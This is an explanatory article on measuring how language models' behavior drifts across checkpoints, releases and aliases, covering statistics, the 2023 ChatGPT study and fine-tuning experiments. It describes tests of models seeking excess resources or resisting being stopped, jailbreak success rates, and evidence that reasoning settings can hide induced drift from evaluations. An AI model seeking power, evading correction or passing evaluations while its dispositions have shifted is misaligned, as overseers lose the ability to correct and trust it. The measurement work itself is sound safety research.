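# Measuring how AI models' behavior drifts across checkpoints and released versions

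## What is being measured when a model's behavior is tracked over time?

Behavioral drift is a change over time, for better or worse, in how a language model or a service built on one responds to the same inputs. Researchers measure it by asking the model the same questions at two or more points in time and comparing the answers. This is hard to do well because a provider may replace the model offered under a given name or change the software around it, and even an unchanged model will often give different answers to the same question.

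Much of the interest in drift is about prediction. A developer may want to claim that a model that now refuses dangerous requests, or accepts correction from its operators, will still do so after further training. One test result cannot support that claim because it does not measure change. The developer needs both the drift rate, μ, which is the average change in a behavior score per unit of time, and the drift variance, σ², which is the variance of the true changes around that average per unit of time. Suppose the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses moves by five percentage points at every update, and is equally likely to rise or fall. The drift rate is zero, but after ten independent updates the share will typically be about sixteen points from where it started. If the share instead falls by one point at every update, the drift variance is zero, but the share is ten points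 lower after ten updates.

### The model and the layers around it

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities are determined by the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, adjusting them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. They then adjust the weights further in fine-tuning, which takes far less computation, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Training runs in small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save at a known step.

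Customers usually access a finished model through an API, where their program sends a request that includes a model name. That name may be a snapshot, meaning a dated model version that the provider says is fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at newer versions without changing the name. Customers can't always tell which from the name alone. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot although its name has no date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. The entries in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) show that the name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three different models between April and September 2026.

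Several further layers sit between the weights and the user:

- The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message.
- A safety classifier screens requests or replies and may block them.
- Routing software picks the model or server that handles a request.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs more cheaply.
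- Serving software does the remaining work, including the random draw of each token.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by the layer where they occur. The model layer includes retraining and quantization. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session.

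Changes outside the weights have had visible effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and an unrelated load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The following spring, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make replies shorter. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but two models later scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and the company removed the line after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in ChatGPT. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

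Anthropic tells customers that the weights behind a model ID stay constant, but that changes to the router, classifiers or sampling code occasionally produce "minor differences" in behavior. The differences can be larger than that. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from one pinned model in June and August. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. For related reasons, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) treats the whole deployed system as the unit of analysis and calls for operators to report drift across updates.

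### What goes into a behavior score

A behavior score turns a reply into a number, for instance 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. It depends on five things:

score = f(v, x, θ, ω, J)

Here v is the version, x the exact prompt, θ the settings, ω the random draw of tokens, and J the scorer. The scorer may be an answer key, a person or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's replies). Drift is the effect of changing v while x, θ and J stay the same, averaged over many draws ω. For a hosted service, v has to include the system layers as well as the weights, because outsiders cannot separate them.

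Test settings deserve more attention than they usually get, because testing a model only in its default setting can miss drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, as it is by default, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same models' answers shifted steadily with the harmful share.

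An imperfect judge can still be useful. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates replies from before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. But this requires the judge to stay the same. A judge model called through an alias can drift too, and its drift will look like drift in the tested model.

### Three measures of change

The simplest measure is the difference in a rate, Δ = p₂ − p₁. If a model refuses 92% of a set of requests in March and 88% in June, Δ is −4 percentage points. This measure shows the direction of change and is easy to interpret, but averaging can hide changes in individual behaviors. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change, although the scores on two of the dimensions clearly did.

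The second measure is the share of prompts whose answer differs between the two dates. If a model answers "yes" to 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions on both dates, Δ is zero, but anywhere from none to all of the answers could have changed. The weakness of this measure is that answers can differ by chance even when the model hasn't changed. If an unchanged model answers "yes" to a question with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. So the share needs a baseline from a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The closest published counterpart Kaplan could find is in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, where two answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

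A third approach compares the whole distribution of outputs. When replies fall into categories, a common choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

D = ½ Σ |P₁(a) − P₂(a)|, summed over all answers a

Kaplan's test of self-interest shows why this can matter. Each question offers the model more resources or access than its task needs, and the model declines, hedges or accepts. Only declining counts as aligned. If an old version declines 60% of the time, hedges 30% and accepts 10%, and a new one declines 60%, hedges 10% and accepts 30%, the aligned rate is identical but D is 0.2. Open-ended text rarely repeats word for word, so researchers first convert it to embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that shifts in the distribution of embeddings over fixed prompts could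 be one trigger for a duty to document a change. A distance does not indicate whether the change was for the better. It also cannot fall below zero, so sampling noise alone pushes it upward.

### Capability and behavior

A model's behavior on a task can be measured as b(v, x), the average score of version v under prompt x. Its capability is the highest value of b over all possible prompts. Nobody can try every prompt, so any test gives only a lower bound on capability. If b falls for one prompt, the newer version may have lost an ability, or it may only need a different prompt to show it.

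*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay replying to the 2023 ChatGPT study, centers on the distinction between capability and behavior. It argues that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which developers do not repeat because it is so expensive, while regular, cheaper fine-tuning shapes behavior. Capability should therefore stay largely the same after release while behavior drifts.

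The first half of that expectation now looks wrong. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with a version of the same architecture and size that it had "only re-post-trained", and reported agent benchmark results far above those of its larger preview model, V4-Pro. The new training may have created abilities or drawn out ones that were already there, and benchmark scores at fixed prompts can't be used to tell which. It is therefore safest to treat most of the series in this field as tracking behavior.

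### Three kinds of series

Measurements of drift also differ in what they count along the horizontal axis.

| Series | Index | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Training step | Architecture; the evaluator's prompts, settings, scorer and serving software | The weights |
| Successive releases | Version | The evaluator's prompts, settings and scorer | Architecture, training data, fine-tuning, system layers |
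| One service name | Calendar date | The name in the request; the evaluator's prompts, settings and scorer | Anything behind the name |

Checkpoints give the cleanest comparison because the evaluator has the weights and runs every copy on the same software. But checkpoints are indexed by training steps, which do not correspond to any fixed number of days, so a drift rate per step is little help in predicting how a product will change over the next year. Releases have dates, but they come at uneven intervals, and each new release combines many changes.

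A calendar series comes closest to a user's experience but leaves the most uncertainty about what changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen under one name. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example by adding a safety filter. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can interrupt a series. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under its old identifier a year later.

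The evaluator's procedure can also make a model appear to drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measures drift by comparing answers given different numbers of days apart, using the difference between two same-day runs as a baseline. For every model, answers given one day apart differed clearly more than same-day answers. One more day of news could hardly explain that. According to the paper, the most likely cause is question order, which was the same in both same-day runs but different the next day.

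The name deepseek-chat shows how much a calendar series can contain. DeepSeek published these dates:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days since previous change |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | – |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | 42 |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | 69 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 96 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | 16 |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | 88 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | 150 |
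| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 32 |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 7 |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | 63 |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash | 144 |

A researcher who tested deepseek-chat once a month would have seen flat stretches and sudden jumps, and might have mistaken the two changes in late September 2025 for one. Some jumps were large; by DeepSeek's own figures, the March 2025 upgrade raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek scheduled the name deepseek-chat to be retired in July 2026, but the company still moves existing names to new models. In October 2026 it did this with deepseek-flash and told customers to keep calling it as before. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a similar update to the alias chat-latest in August 2026.

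### How much providers disclose

DeepSeek's upgrades were public and dated. A silent update, by contrast, changes a deployed system's behavior without disclosure tied to a version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to assess how well outsiders could notice such updates from the public record. One rater scored nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, using their public documentation and standard APIs. A co-author then audited whether the evidence justified each score. Nobody else scored the providers independently, so agreement between raters was not measured.

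All nine providers expose versioned identifiers, but only five document one that customers can pin. Two publish a full mapping from aliases to snapshots. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated for safety. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and no public document connects them. Anthropic comes closest because it names the snapshot it evaluated, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest values across several internal versions.

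These scores measure disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a model drifted or that a provider misbehaved. Providing the missing link is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, so that an evaluator can check later that the files are bit for bit the same. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that with closed services, outsiders cannot directly tell whether a change under a stable name came from the model or from the layers around it. Collecting the data also carries some contractual risk, since six of the nine providers have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to cover it.

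## What did the 2023 study of ChatGPT find, and what survives the criticism?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of behavioral drift. It compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, that OpenAI dated March and June 2023. The paper first appeared in July 2023, followed by a longer revision in October, and the Harvard Data Science Review published the study in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). The models are obsolete, but the study is still worth knowing because its most famous number depended on the choice of test questions.

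### Design and results

Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to each snapshot through OpenAI's API. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.1, close to the minimum. For each task, they recorded one main metric, the length of the replies in characters, and the share of prompts whose final answer changed, which they called the mismatch rate.

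The revised paper has eight tasks:

- deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers is prime or composite;
- counting the "happy" numbers in each of 500 short intervals (a number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1);
- responding to 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly;
- answering 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls;
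- answering "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from several Wikipedia passages, through an agent built with the software framework LangChain;
- solving 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode;
- answering questions from the US medical licensing exam;
- solving 467 visual puzzles from the ARC dataset, written out as grids of numbers.

| Task | Main metric | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
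|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered directly | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Multi-hop questions | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| Code | Accepted exactly as delivered | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
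| Medical exam | Correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

These figures come from the paper's charts, which sometimes disagree with its text. In the text, GPT-3.5's score on the medical exam falls by 0.8 points, but in the chart it rises slightly. The text also reports identical March and June outputs for over 90% of the visual puzzles, while the chart shows mismatch rates of 64.5% and 77.1% for the two models.

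On the first five tasks, the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 moved in opposite directions, so a single statement about whether "ChatGPT" improved would be wrong for one of them. Some of the declines were probably intended. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions directly and became more resistant to a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions). With that jailbreak added, GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

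GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by 4.5 points, but its mismatch rate was 12.2%, so the June version must have corrected some old errors while making new ones.

According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider, but Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. In a July 20 blog update, OpenAI said that most metrics had improved but conceded that performance on some tasks might have declined.

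### How 2.4% became 51.1%

The headlines came from the first version of the prime-number test, in which GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic.

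Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on composite numbers, which the study had left out. They generated 500 in the same range, 1,000 to 20,000, each the product of two primes. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" to these numbers too, and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that the change was in their default answers. Kapoor later speculated to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on more composite numbers and fewer primes after March.

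In the revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The measured drop shrank from 95 points to 33, although the model's answers on the primes were the same as in the original version.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Accuracy on a mixed set still reflects both sensitivity, which is how well the model's answers distinguish primes from composites, and response bias, which is its tendency to give one answer whatever the number. Readers can calculate each separately from the confusion matrices in the revised paper, which show the model's answers for primes and for composites.

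It is easy to read the matrices the wrong way up, but the reported accuracies settle which row is which. In March the correct answers have to be the 35.2% of items that were composites called composite and the 48.8% that were primes called prime, which add up to 84.0%. In June they are 49.9% and 1.2%, which add up to 51.1%. Swapping the rows would give 15.6% and 48.9%. Converted to counts, GPT-4's answers were:

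| Version and true category | "Prime" | "Composite" | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 500 primes | 488 | 9 | 3 |
| March, 500 composites | 147 | 352 | 1 |
| June, 500 primes | 12 | 488 | 0 |
| June, 500 composites | 1 | 499 | 0 |

Let H be the share of primes that the model calls prime, and F the share of composites that it calls prime. Signal detection theory, a standard method from psychology, treats each answer as the result of comparing some noisy evidence with a threshold. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for primes and composites, then

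d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is d′, which is zero when the model calls primes and composites "prime" equally often. Bias is c, which is zero when the model favors neither answer, negative when it leans towards "prime" and positive when it leans towards "composite".

| GPT-4 | March | June | Change |
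|---|---|---|---|
| H | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| F | 29.4% | 0.2% | −29.2 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.52 | 0.90 | −1.62 |
| Bias, c | −0.72 | 2.43 | +3.15 |

Sensitivity and bias both changed, but bias moved about twice as far. The model went from a moderate bias towards answering "prime" to an extreme bias towards answering "composite".

The June sensitivity estimate is uncertain because F is based on the model calling one of 500 composites prime. A 95% confidence interval for one in 500 extends to about 1.1%. If the true rate were that high, d′ would be about 0.3 instead of 0.9. If the model had called no composites prime, d′ would have no finite value. The conclusion about bias is more robust, since c would still be above 2 at a rate of 1.1%.

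The conclusion depends on the signal detection model. The plain difference H − F falls from 68 points to 2, which looks like an almost total loss of sensitivity. But in June GPT-4 answered "composite" 987 times out of 1,000, which left very little room for a difference between primes and composites to show. Of its 13 "prime" answers, 12 were right, which would be unlikely if the answers had nothing to do with the numbers.

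Sensitivity also depends on which composites are in the test. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A rule that labels these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. An 84% score therefore required very little arithmetic, though the match doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the last digit. This explains how the March version could do well on one set of composites and very badly on another. On the critics' harder composites, F would be close to H and d′ close to zero.

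The two sides also interpret the model's written reasoning differently. For the number 19,997, the March version listed the primes to check, up to 139, then stated that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of correct reasoning steps. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same reply as evidence that the model only pretended to check, because it never did the divisions. The critics seem right that the reply is no evidence of a calculation. Chen and colleagues also inspected eight randomly chosen replies and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. But a model that is right 84% of the time would be expected to get about seven out of eight right.

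### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The second objection concerned the programming task. Chen and colleagues sent each reply straight to LeetCode's automatic judge, which runs the code against a set of tests. The June versions usually put the code between two lines of formatting marks, which chat windows use to display code neatly. Those marks aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole reply. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that, in the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct, and so had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be more helpful.

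The revised paper also reports the results with the extra text removed. GPT-4's score then rises from 52% to 70%, and GPT-3.5's rises from 46% to 48%. The test had only 50 problems, so GPT-4's gain amounts to nine more solutions, but there is no sign of the drop from 52% to 10%. The prompt had asked for only the code, so a customer whose software ran the replies directly would have seen most of them fail. However, the drop to 10% would have misled someone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

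Chen and colleagues interpreted this and several other declines as a loss of instruction following, and added a test of instruction following to the revised paper. The most dramatic result has the same problem as the code result. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 200 abstracts met some condition, such as containing numbers, and told it to put its answer, "yes or no", in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but the June version did use the brackets and failed only because it capitalized "Yes". Another result is harder to dismiss. When told not to use "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

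Strict scoring can exaggerate gains as well. GPT-4's rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on multi-hop questions is the largest improvement in the study. In the paper's example, the March version had found the correct answer, but its reply was not in the format LangChain required, so the agent returned an error message. At least part of the improvement was therefore in formatting, and the study doesn't separate that part from any improvement in finding answers.

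### Was any ability lost?

The broadest objection to the study is that a change in behavior is not necessarily a loss of capability. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence that capability had declined, and said that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it. The opinion survey fits this objection well, since a model that replies that it has no personal opinions has not lost the ability to choose option A or B.

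The happy-number task is the best evidence against the critics, and it was not in the version they criticized. A default answer can't explain GPT-4's March score of 83.6%, because the correct count varied from 0 to 4 and the best fixed guesses, always "0" or always "1", would have scored only about 33%. In March, GPT-4 worked through the numbers one by one, in replies that averaged 2,163 characters. In June, its replies averaged 10 characters, it answered "1" about three-quarters of the time, and it scored 35.2%, hardly better than a fixed guess.

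Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had stopped showing its working in response to that prompt, and that the instruction to think step by step had lost nearly all its benefit. They didn't search for a different wording that would have brought the working back, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-4's behavior drifted but weak evidence that it lost a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction may not have mattered much to users, since software built around the old prompt would break either way.

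### What two dates can show

Testing on two dates is enough to show a difference, and several of the differences in this study are far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues checked this directly for one task, a survey, by running each version twice. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed, several times the share that differed between two runs of the same version. The smaller changes are less certain. GPT-3.5 answered two sensitive questions in March and eight in June, and Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues do not state the resolution of their measurements.

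Two dates can't supply a drift rate that is useful for prediction, or any estimate of drift variance. Leaving measurement noise aside, the change over t months is

Δ = μt + e

where e is the random part of the change, with variance σ²t. The study gives one value of Δ for each task, and there are two unknowns. GPT-4's fall of 48.4 points on happy numbers could be a steady decline of about 16 points a month with no randomness. It could equally be a single large random move around an average of zero. The first reading implies an accuracy below zero by September, which is impossible, but the data from March and June alone give no way to choose between a slower decline, a one-time drop and a temporary dip.

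The study's eight tasks show how unevenly one transition affected different behaviors. They can't show how much drift varies from one period to the next, because that takes several periods and the study covers only one. Chen and colleagues could not easily have extended it, because OpenAI's API offered only two major versions of each model when they wrote, and the company kept old snapshots available for only a few months.

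## How large must a change be before it can be told from measurement noise?

A difference between two test dates is evidence of drift only if it is larger than the differences that appear when the model stays the same. Those differences can be large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same 27 mathematics problems twice with the same settings. It solved 19 the first time and 15 the second. If the runs had taken place a month apart, an evaluator would have recorded a drop of 15 percentage points in an unchanged model.

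### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise comes from the random draw of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, because the software then always takes the most probable token, but repeated replies can still differ because of rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so the sum of the same numbers depends slightly on the order in which a machine adds them. Different processors use different orders, and one processor may change its order when it handles several requests in a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text. When Kaplan ran one model at zero temperature on two machines, the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens.

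Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and to a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then counted the distinct replies as a share of all runs. The share averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama at a temperature of zero, and 0.99 for both at 0.7. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05, because it would give one distinct reply in 20 or 30 runs, so the Llama figure means about two or three different replies per prompt. This measure counts every change of wording, which makes it a poor guide to the noise in a behavior score such as a refusal rate, where differently worded refusals count the same.

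A model's final answers can vary much less than its wording. When Chen and colleagues repeated their opinion survey on the same version of GPT-3.5, the mismatch rate between runs was only 2.8% for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The noise more than doubled between versions, so measuring it only on the March version would have understated it for the June version.

For scores of 0 or 1, this kind of mismatch rate converts directly into measurement noise. Let m be the share of n questions whose score differs between two runs of an unchanged model. Each of those questions is equally likely to have moved up or down, so the difference between the two average scores has variance m/n. That is the noise of two measurements, which makes the noise variance of one

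s² = m/(2n)

If two runs reach different outcomes on 7% of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points on 1,500 questions and 3.7 points on 50. On a set of 40 hard problems that included the 27 in mathematics, Kaplan's model reached a different outcome on 9 when it tried again. At that rate, the standard deviation on 27 problems is about 9 points, so a fall of 15 points is less than two standard deviations and unremarkable.

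The choice of questions adds another kind of noise. Thirty questions about power-seeking are a small sample of those an evaluator could have asked, and a different thirty would have given a somewhat different measure of drift. The wording of each question adds further error. So does the judge, because it may score the same reply differently on two occasions and its provider may replace it.

### Comparing the same questions twice

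An evaluator can remove much of this noise by asking the same questions on both dates and comparing the answers question by question. Suppose a model gives the aligned answer 98% of the time to half the questions in a large pool, and 2% of the time to the other half. If the evaluator draws 100 new questions for each date, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/100), or 7.1 points, mostly because one set may contain more questions from the 98% half. If the evaluator uses the same 100 questions on both dates, their difficulty cancels out and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.98 × 0.02/100), or 2.0 points.

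Evaluators often ask each question in several wordings, but the answers to six wordings of one question tend to agree, so treating them as six independent pieces of evidence makes the result look more precise than it is. Kaplan's October 2026 study of disposition drift therefore resamples whole questions. From a set of 30 questions, the procedure draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every answer to each one, and recalculates the drift. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, and when the variance triples, 180 prompts provide only as much information as 60 independent ones.

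### How small a drift can a test detect?

The October study is a single-author preprint on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately. It is still useful here because it also reports how well its test works. The test has 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classifies the replies.

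Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, which gave 40 null tests on each set of questions. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 tests on self-interest, as expected by chance alone, in 1 of 40 on oversight, and in none on harmful requests.

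Kaplan also divided the noise by source. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in a comparison and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between the models that varied from question to question. Even at 16%, a perfect classifier would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, while doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%, so a limited budget is better spent on more questions. Results were similar in the September study, where a judge that rated replies on a seven-point scale accounted for 8% of the variance on one model and 12% on the other.

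The minimum detectable drift follows from the standard error, SE. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the estimate is more than 1.96 SE from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 SE, noise would pull the estimate below the threshold about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true drift has to be another 0.84 SE larger:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

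Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. These are Kaplan's figures in percentage points, from comparisons that showed little or no drift:

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
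| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Qwen is steadiest with reasoning on because it then gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, which leaves little room for its answers to vary. For the other configurations, detecting a 5-point drift on self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions. A score near 100% also leaves little room to measure an improvement, and it can make a decline look smaller than it is. Kaplan advises evaluators to write questions on which the model initially scores away from both ends of the scale, even though the answers will then be noisier.

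Rare behaviors are much harder to track. An evaluator needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have the usual 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Asking a dozen questions hundreds of times each does not meet this requirement, because replies to the same question are not independent.

A null test measures only the noise from conditions that vary between its two samples. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers differed by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect in its steadiest configuration. In the one server comparison reported in full, the later reading was 2.8 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. The gap shrank to 0.3 points after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, often because the model had misinterpreted the question, so the way the classifier handled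 those replies may be part of the cause. Customers of a hosted service can't choose the server, so they would do better to spread their null tests over several days and times than to send the same request twice in a row.

### What a finding of no change means

A test may find no significant difference only because it was too weak to detect one. An equivalence bound shows how much drift is still consistent with the data. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% because the claim involves two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

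In one comparison from the October study, the measured drift was −1.2 points with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. In another, it was −4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither drift is statistically significant, but the second result is compatible with a fall of nine points, so it gives a safety team very little reassurance.

An evaluator should also decide in advance on a margin, the largest drift that is too small to matter, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that fits the result. Kaplan fixed the margin beforehand in the September study, at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In the October study, the reference margin of 5 percentage points came from planning, but Kaplan acknowledges that it was not fixed before the measurements.

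### A test with known doses of drift

An instrument also needs to be checked against changes of known strength, because one that always read zero would pass every null test. Kaplan's fine-tuning of both models on medical advice provided this check. Every training set had 6,000 questions and answers, so only the share of harmful advice varied. Each fine-tuned model was compared with a copy trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning on harmless material can also change behavior. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

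The table gives the resulting drift in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful, the same weights produced a drift of 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is too small to detect, and 30.4 points with it off, which is clearly more than noise.

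A ceiling effect could explain part of the gap, since reasoning pushes every version towards 100%, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. With reasoning off, the aligned rate fell from 87.8% to about 57.4%, a drop of 1.68 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an aligned answer). With reasoning on, Qwen started at 96.6%, and the same drop in log-odds would have lowered its rate to about 84%, a fall of 12 points. The measured fall was 1.2 points, and the upper end of its interval was 3.2 points.

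A small amount of reasoning hides most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan limited how many tokens Qwen could use before answering, and the drift fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7 points with 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length also seemed to hide some of the drift, but much less, and that result is less certain. The training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, because its examples contained no reasoning. Or reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and most doses were tested with only one training run.

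The settings used to test a model are therefore part of the measurement. The 75% copy of Qwen gave aligned answers about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 57% with it off, so switching reasoning off would alone look like a drift of 38 points. Providers change reasoning settings on live products, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026. A series of tests that uses the default setting will record such a change as drift, while one that always keeps reasoning on may miss a change in the weights that appears when customers turn reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

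### When the judge changes

Kaplan attributes a small share of the noise to the classifier, but this applies only while the classifier stays the same. A new classifier can shift every score at once, and asking more questions doesn't average out that shift.

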